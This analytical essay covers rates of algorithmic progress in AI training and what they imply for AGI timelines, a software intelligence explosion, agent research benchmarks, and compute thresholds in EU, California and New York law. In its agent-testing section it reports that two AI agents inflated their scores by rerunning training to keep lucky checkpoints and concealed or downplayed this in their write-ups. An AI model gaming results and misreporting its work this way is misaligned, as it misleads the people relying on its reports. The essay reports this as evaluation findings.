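Turning the loss record into a rate of algorithmic progress takes two more pieces of information, and OpenAI has published neither. One is the scaling curve for this dataset. If the irreducible loss were zero and the exponent for compute 0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be worth 37× as much effective compute. With an irreducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1, it would be worth about 95×. The other is how much actual compute grew, because only the remainder can come from better algorithms and data:

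| Growth in training compute | Remainder if effective compute grew 37× | Remainder if it grew 95× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 12× | 32× |
| 30× | 1.2× | 3.2× |

The same loss record is therefore compatible with almost no algorithmic progress or with a great deal of it. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help but would still not separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. To separate them, a developer would have to reveal what it trained on or, better, repeat Patel and Han's experiment with its own recipes and data.

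Outsiders' guesses about training compute can be far off. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models take, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If an analyst assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model that took 3 × 10^25, the estimate of its efficiency will be ten times too low. That error alone could make a 10× gain over a model from a year earlier look like no progress.

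Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss record therefore shows no advance from GPT-4o to o3, while the fixed-score method would show a large gain in efficiency. That gain would be inflated if the analyst left out the compute that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

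## What the estimates do to AI timelines

Forecasters combine the rate of algorithmic progress with the growth of training compute to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. They also use the rate to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Published rates range from under 2× to more than 10× a year, so either result can change greatly depending on which rate they use.

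### Multiplying compute by algorithms

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms and data. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by g × a. The time needed for a thousandfold rise is

years = ln(1,000) / ln(g × a)

The table rounds the historical growth in training compute, 4.2× a year, to 4× and adds two slower cases:

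| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 2× | Compute stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | 3.7 years | 5.9 years | 14.7 years |
| 3× | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |

If compute keeps growing 4× a year, the projected date comes less than two years sooner when training efficiency improves 10× a year instead of 1.6×. If compute stopped growing, the same difference would bring the date forward by almost twelve years.

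The last column is probably too optimistic, because most of these rates come from periods when compute was growing, which increased any gain that depends on scale. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, or nearly 11 years at Forethought's 13-month doubling time for fixed compute, compared with about 6 years at its 7-month doubling time for growing compute. Even 11 years may be too short, since past gains include the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

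Ajeya Cotra's prominent "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence. According to Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

A forecast also needs a target, and nobody knows how much effective compute a given ability requires. If the forecaster sets the target by extrapolating a past trend, the assumed rate of efficiency gains matters much less. Suppose a capability score has risen 10 points a year and the target is 30 points away. Those 30 points need a 1,728-fold increase in effective compute if it grew 12× a year, or a 64,000-fold increase if it grew 40× a year, but the forecast is three years in both cases. The efficiency rate affects the date only if something changes, such as the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing,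 the forecast would be 6.8 years with efficiency gains of 3× a year and 4.8 years with gains of 10× a year.

### The feedback argument

The rate itself could also change. Better algorithms let a company run more capable AI systems, or more copies of them, on the same chips. If those systems do the company's research, they find further improvements sooner, which makes the next generation of systems even better at research. If this loop kept accelerating without more chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

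Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount they do each month. To double efficiency again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take:

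| Returns, r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

This is why 1 is the threshold. Above it, progress keeps speeding up until something outside the formula stops it, and below it, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The formula ignores the fact that the number of copies of an AI a company can run depends on the cost of using a model, which may not fall as fast as the cost of training one.

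### Why the past rate matters, and the compute bottleneck

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast total research effort has grown:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in total effort)

If total effort tripled each year (an illustrative figure), efficiency gains of 3× a year would give r = 1, exactly at the threshold. Gains of 10× a year would give 2.1, and gains of 1.6× would give 0.4. Whether the formula predicts an explosion can therefore depend on which published rate is used.

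Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that existing estimates of r, which lie on both sides of 1, use the rate of 3× a year from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. Anson Ho now favours about 10×, and writes for Epoch AI that the higher rate should raise r several-fold, though the formula above gives a factor of 2.1. If Parker Whitfill's criticism is right and growth was up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated, r would instead be up to nine times lower.

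Correcting for gains that depend on scale also lowers r. If much of past progress came from using a few inventions in ever-larger training runs, some of the gains attributed to researchers also needed more compute. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat those gains. Replacing Forethought's 7-month doubling time with its 13-month one would cut r by nearly half, almost cancelling the increase from Ho's higher rate. The two corrections come from different data, so their similar size is a coincidence.

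Experiments also need compute. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. AI systems doing research could propose thousands of ideas a day, but they would still have to wait for large test runs to find out which ones work.

People who expect an explosion reply that automated researchers might find methods that give large gains without more compute, or many smaller gains that add up. Gains from better data might also depend less on scale, in which case AI systems could improve their successors by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning. Ho thinks such gains are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already, but concedes that a large population of brilliant AI researchers might do better.

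Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an intelligence explosion more likely. If new kinds of improvement become available as compute grows, past improvements are weak evidence of what researchers could find with 10^32 FLOP. Good ideas would also be easier to notice at larger scales. If the Transformer were first invented today, a well-built one might look 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might look 100 times as efficient, which researchers could notice without much skill. But this argument applies to an explosion that begins after compute has grown enormously, so it offers little support for one that begins with today's chips.

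Ho concluded that an explosion had become less likely, but he did not rule it out. He estimated about a 15% chance that AI research will speed up enough to raise software efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines effective compute and research feedback in one model. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The original model used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, to estimate the effective compute needed for this milestone. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

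By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about how horizons grow with effective compute. The group added two other ways to set the target, company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. For uplift, they estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double. With each doubling, an uplift of 1.5× would grow to 2×, then 3×, then 5×. These changes shortened their forecasts only slightly.

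The large change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

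If scores on this index rise twice as fast as before, the pace of algorithmic progress may have much more than doubled. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which previously grew 12× a year, with 4× from compute and 3× from algorithms and data. For scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144× a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If compute still grew 4× a year, algorithms and data would have to contribute 36× instead of 3×.

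That pace is fast enough to raise some doubt about the measurement. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

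In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate gives a factor of 1.3, which would have been much less surprising.

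They then forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI:

| Method | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× speedup | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
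| Extrapolating how much faster research goes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

All the group's forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%.

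Several of these methods extrapolate a recent trend directly, so they depend on whether the acceleration at Anthropic is real and will continue, and hardly at all on whether past algorithmic progress was 3× or 10× a year. Most of the five also rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent forecasts. The earliest date comes from a small set of simulations that the group considered unlikely three months earlier. The group has not established why its model was wrong, so it is hard to know whether keeping those simulations corrects the mistake.

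*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also relies on METR's report. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said it might meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. A naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds would give superintelligence within a year.

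### Testing AI agents on training efficiency

These forecasts depend on AI being able to do the work that makes training more efficient. Researchers can test this more directly by asking AI agents to rediscover improvements people have already made.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 tasks built from the NanoGPT speedrun. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. Its score is the share of the humans' time saving that it reproduced. If the next record cut training from 10 minutes to 5, an agent that cut it to 8 would score 40%.

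Every agent averaged under 20% without hints. The best, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, reached about 40% with pseudocode for the solution and 46% when it also had written descriptions. It did worse when it had to build on its own code instead of the human record holder's, recovering about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. An agent with this problem could not sustain the feedback loop, but these models are from early 2025.

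By August 2026 agents were doing far better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents worked for up to about nine days without internet access. They started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600:

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed |
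| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 achieved a 1.21× speedup in steps, compared with 1.27× for the human entry. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 isn't meaningful, but Fable 5's lead over both is much too large to be explained by that variation.

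The models mostly tried similar ideas and differed in how well they tested them. Weaker ones rejected an idea after a single run, or because their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and removed old changes that had stopped helping. They also retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe, which is sensible when gains interact. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled published techniques, so it is hard to tell how much the agents worked out and how much they remembered.

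Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that is harder for models to pass by remembering the answer. They chose a recent reinforcement-learning method that the models had not seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent something comparable. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal wall-clock time, it achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

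Both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones, and their working notes show they knew it would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. A company that relied on such agents without checking their work would accumulate false gains, much as the optimizer literature did with badly tuned baselines.

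Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper still failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea is not the only obstacle.

Fable 5's very different results in the two tests are compatible. The speedrun gives quick, clear feedback and rewards combinations of known tricks. Prime Intellect also fixed the random seeds and required an average over eight runs, which made it hard to benefit from luck. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more broadly that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

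### No clear acceleration in public records

If AI were already speeding up the search for efficiency gains, public records might be falling faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examines seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image classification, the chess program Stockfish and commercial optimization software. None showed a clear acceleration.

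Five of the speedrun's records were credited to AI, and together they accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. In the image contest, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not outstanding by the contest's historical standards. Stockfish had one change credited to a language model, which made it 0.6% faster. By contrast, reports of security flaws rose sharply in 2026. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those 39.

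This doesn't contradict METR's later report on Anthropic. Companies have good reason to keep efficiency gains secret, and people may have spent more on AI for finding security flaws than for breaking speedrun records. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models, so outsiders may lack tools that its own researchers have.

A large gain on one component can also produce only a small gain overall. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. An AI could make many discoveries of that kind before they noticeably changed the yearly rate of efficiency gains.

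## What the estimates do to compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI developers must assess and report the risks of their models. The threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, so as training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models without crossing it. Matching the capability of a model trained at the threshold today could take a tenth as much compute in about five years or in one, depending on which published rate of progress is right.

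### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the three thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text of July 2026, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

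California's SB 53, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarizes, has a threshold of 10^26. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would pass the European threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens and the American ones after about 170 trillion.

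| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who has the full duties | Any developer above the threshold | Developers above it with revenue over $500 million | Developers above it with revenue over $500 million |
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

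In Congress, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also uses 10^26.

The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Its criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset.

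New York's definition has no such exception. A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. If that count matches the legal definition, Anthropic could release some of the world's most capable models without the transparency report that New York will require for each new frontier model.

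### What developers have to count

Both state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Neither definition mentions synthetic data. The Commission goes into much more detail in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities:

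| Counted | Not counted |
| --- | --- |
| All training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Writing private synthetic data, including text the developer throws away | Writing synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
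| | Research that only taught people how to train more efficiently |

These rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 6 trillion are synthetic, selected from 24 trillion that another model of the same size generated. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, generating the 24 trillion took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If discarded text did not count, the total would be 7.2 × 10^24. If all the synthetic text were public, only the 6 × 10^24 FLOP used for training would count.

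Developers can estimate compute from the number of chips and hours or from the 6ND formula, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A 30% error equals about three months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, so it matters less than several years of such progress.

When the original developer modifies its own model, the extra compute counts toward the same total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this limit is high enough to exclude most fine-tuning.

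It would also leave out some very effective modifications. For example, preparing Davidson and colleagues' method of picking the best of 100 answers took less than 1/600 of the compute that would make the modifier responsible.

### How fast a threshold drifts

Suppose that a model first reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed for that capability then falls by a factor of a each year. It falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(a) years:

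| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^23 is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | 4.9 | 9.8 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10^22 |

The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, a capability that once took enough compute to put a model in the most heavily regulated class would take only 10^23 FLOP two years later. The last column is close to the present situation because the European threshold dates from 2023.

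Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has historically grown 4.2× a year. At that rate, a leading run would be about 74 times as large after three years, so more and more models pass a fixed threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months.

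The same threshold can therefore be too low to single out the most advanced models and too high to catch every model with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023. Raising it would help with the first problem and make the second worse.

The AI Act mainly addresses the first. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. A capability can therefore stop counting as high-impact once better models appear. This makes sense if the main concern is new and poorly understood risks, but less sense for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, since that model is just as dangerous after a better one appears.

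### Which yearly rate to use

The 1.6× rate, from the NanoGPT speedrun, is probably too low for this purpose. The speedrun's training runs use at least about a million times less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a developer near that threshold can also use better data, reinforcement learning and any methods that work best in large models. Some gains may shrink with scale, as Muon's did in some tests, but they would have to shrink a lot to offset these additional gains.

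At Scher's catch-up estimates of 16× to 60× a year, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about seven to ten months. These rates probably overstate research progress, partly because some developers train on stronger models' outputs.

A regulator may want to know how soon a second company could reach a capability while staying below the threshold. That depends partly on the help the company gets from the leader's model. Catch-up estimates leave out the teacher's compute, as do the European rules. But they are less suitable for models with a lot of post-training, because they mostly leave out post-training compute, which the law counts. For those models, the drift under the legal definition should be slower than 16× to 60×.

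These rates also track loss, image recognition or general benchmarks rather than measuring dangerous abilities directly. The compute needed for a particular skill could fall much faster if developers deliberately trained for it. The 3× and 10× rows are reasonable cases to plan for, but the evidence is too weak to predict when a threshold will stop working.

### Arguments against thresholds and for a first filter

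Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds as currently designed will probably fail to reduce risk. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models also often outperform older, larger ones, and Hooker's examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before.

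Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3, but by the 6ND rule it took only about five times as much compute, because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion. The comparison is therefore less damaging to compute thresholds than the difference in parameters implies, but a fivefold drop in compute within a year is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

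If governments do use thresholds, Hooker recommends adjusting them as the compute that developers use changes each year, and combining them with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the list of regulated models short. It would also rise as the compute needed for older capabilities fell, leaving that compute even further below the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but argue it is the best first filter available. It correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what safeguards each model needs.

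The European rules partly work this way. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even if training has not finished. A benchmark needs a trained model, so it can't be used this early except through a forecast.

Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler that regulators should not rely on compute alone. How often a compute threshold misses a dangerous model, and what happens then, matters more. A false alarm takes time and paperwork, but the developer can contest it. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to notice the model by other means before designating it. The threshold is therefore much safer if regulators have already studied similar abilities in larger models.

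### Wider access and a higher frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown give a reason to expect this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better efficiency lets more developers reach an existing capability (the access effect) and lets each developer get better performance from the compute it already has (the performance effect).

If one developer can train with 10^24 FLOP and another with 10^26, and efficiency improves tenfold for both, the smaller developer can match what used to take 10^25 FLOP and the larger one can reach what would have taken 10^27. The larger developer is still 100 times ahead in effective compute. Dangerous abilities should therefore tend to appear first in the largest runs, where a compute threshold works best.

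On a fixed budget of 10^24 FLOP, the smaller developer would match the larger one's original model after 4.2 years if training efficiency improved 3× a year, or after two years at 10×. If its budget also doubled every year, it would take about 2.6 years at 3×. Governments could use that time to test the new ability and prepare defences. But the smaller developer would still be below all three thresholds when it caught up, so a threshold can give early warning without stopping the ability from spreading.

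The example assumes that both developers have equally good methods. The delay will be longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret, and it could be much shorter if the leader sells access to its model and others train on the outputs.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation weakens a compute threshold because a student model can have abilities that took far more compute to develop than its legal total includes. Under the European guidelines, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP has the same legal total whether its teacher model took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train, apart from any compute used to generate private training text. The Commission could still designate such a student, but the developer would have no automatic duty to report it.

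New York's legislature tried to address this in its original 2025 bill, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The amended definition drops this provision. Even the original rule would not have covered many models that are inexpensive to distill, since distilling a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek-R1 would take only about 10^21 FLOP, including the compute to generate the training text.

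Reinforcement learning fits the laws better, because the compute used for it counts toward the thresholds. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the European threshold if its developer then used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not explicitly cover the compute used to generate a model's answers during this training. It probably counts, since developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard.

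None of the three totals includes the compute used to run the finished model. A company could therefore get better answers by spending more on each one, for example by generating 100 and picking the best, without bringing the model closer to a threshold.

The revenue limits leave another gap. In New York, a developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about a frontier model, but it doesn't need a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. As training gets cheaper, more companies of this size will be able to build highly capable models. In its findings, *California SB 53* (2025) warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

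### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to update the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, and the figure in the July text is unchanged.

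A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a report every year from 2028 and recommend updates to the law if it sees a need. California's Department of Technology has a similar task from 2027. New York's department also has broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it would probably take another vote. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a given capability could fall tenfold between annual reports.

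### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, the exponential of loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Companies would commit not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set further limits in the same way.

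A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These are proposals for an agreement between companies. No law uses perplexity as a threshold.

A perplexity limit would solve part of the drift problem. If a new optimizer or dataset lets a developer reach a lower loss with the same compute, the model moves closer to the perplexity limit but no closer to a compute threshold. Regulators would not need to know the yearly rate of algorithmic progress to keep the limit up to date.

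But they might need to act quickly. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's private test, and OpenAI's models had reached about 0.76 by November. At the rate that METR's Cotra and Denain measured for most of 2026, the loss would reach that range in about five or six months. At the slower average rate since GPT-3.5, it would take a year to a year and a half.

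Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that the measure is incomplete and easy to game. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, such as those that separate GPT-4o from OpenAI's later reasoning models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also reports his warning that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. That objection is weaker against a compute threshold, because all three laws at least count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

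A limit would also give companies a reason to keep their measured loss high. Since OpenAI's test consists of code, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. It could also stop pretraining early and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning. Either way, the company could release a model as capable as one that had crossed the limit.

Comparing companies would be difficult even if they all acted in good faith, because each measures loss on its own private code and their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and makes its models look closer to a common limit than they are. Measuring loss per byte would remove most of that difference. The companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on and that someone outside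 the companies kept secret.

Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone. Kaplan also discusses outside evaluators who work inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay includes such outside checks, and without them each company would be reporting its own score on its own test.
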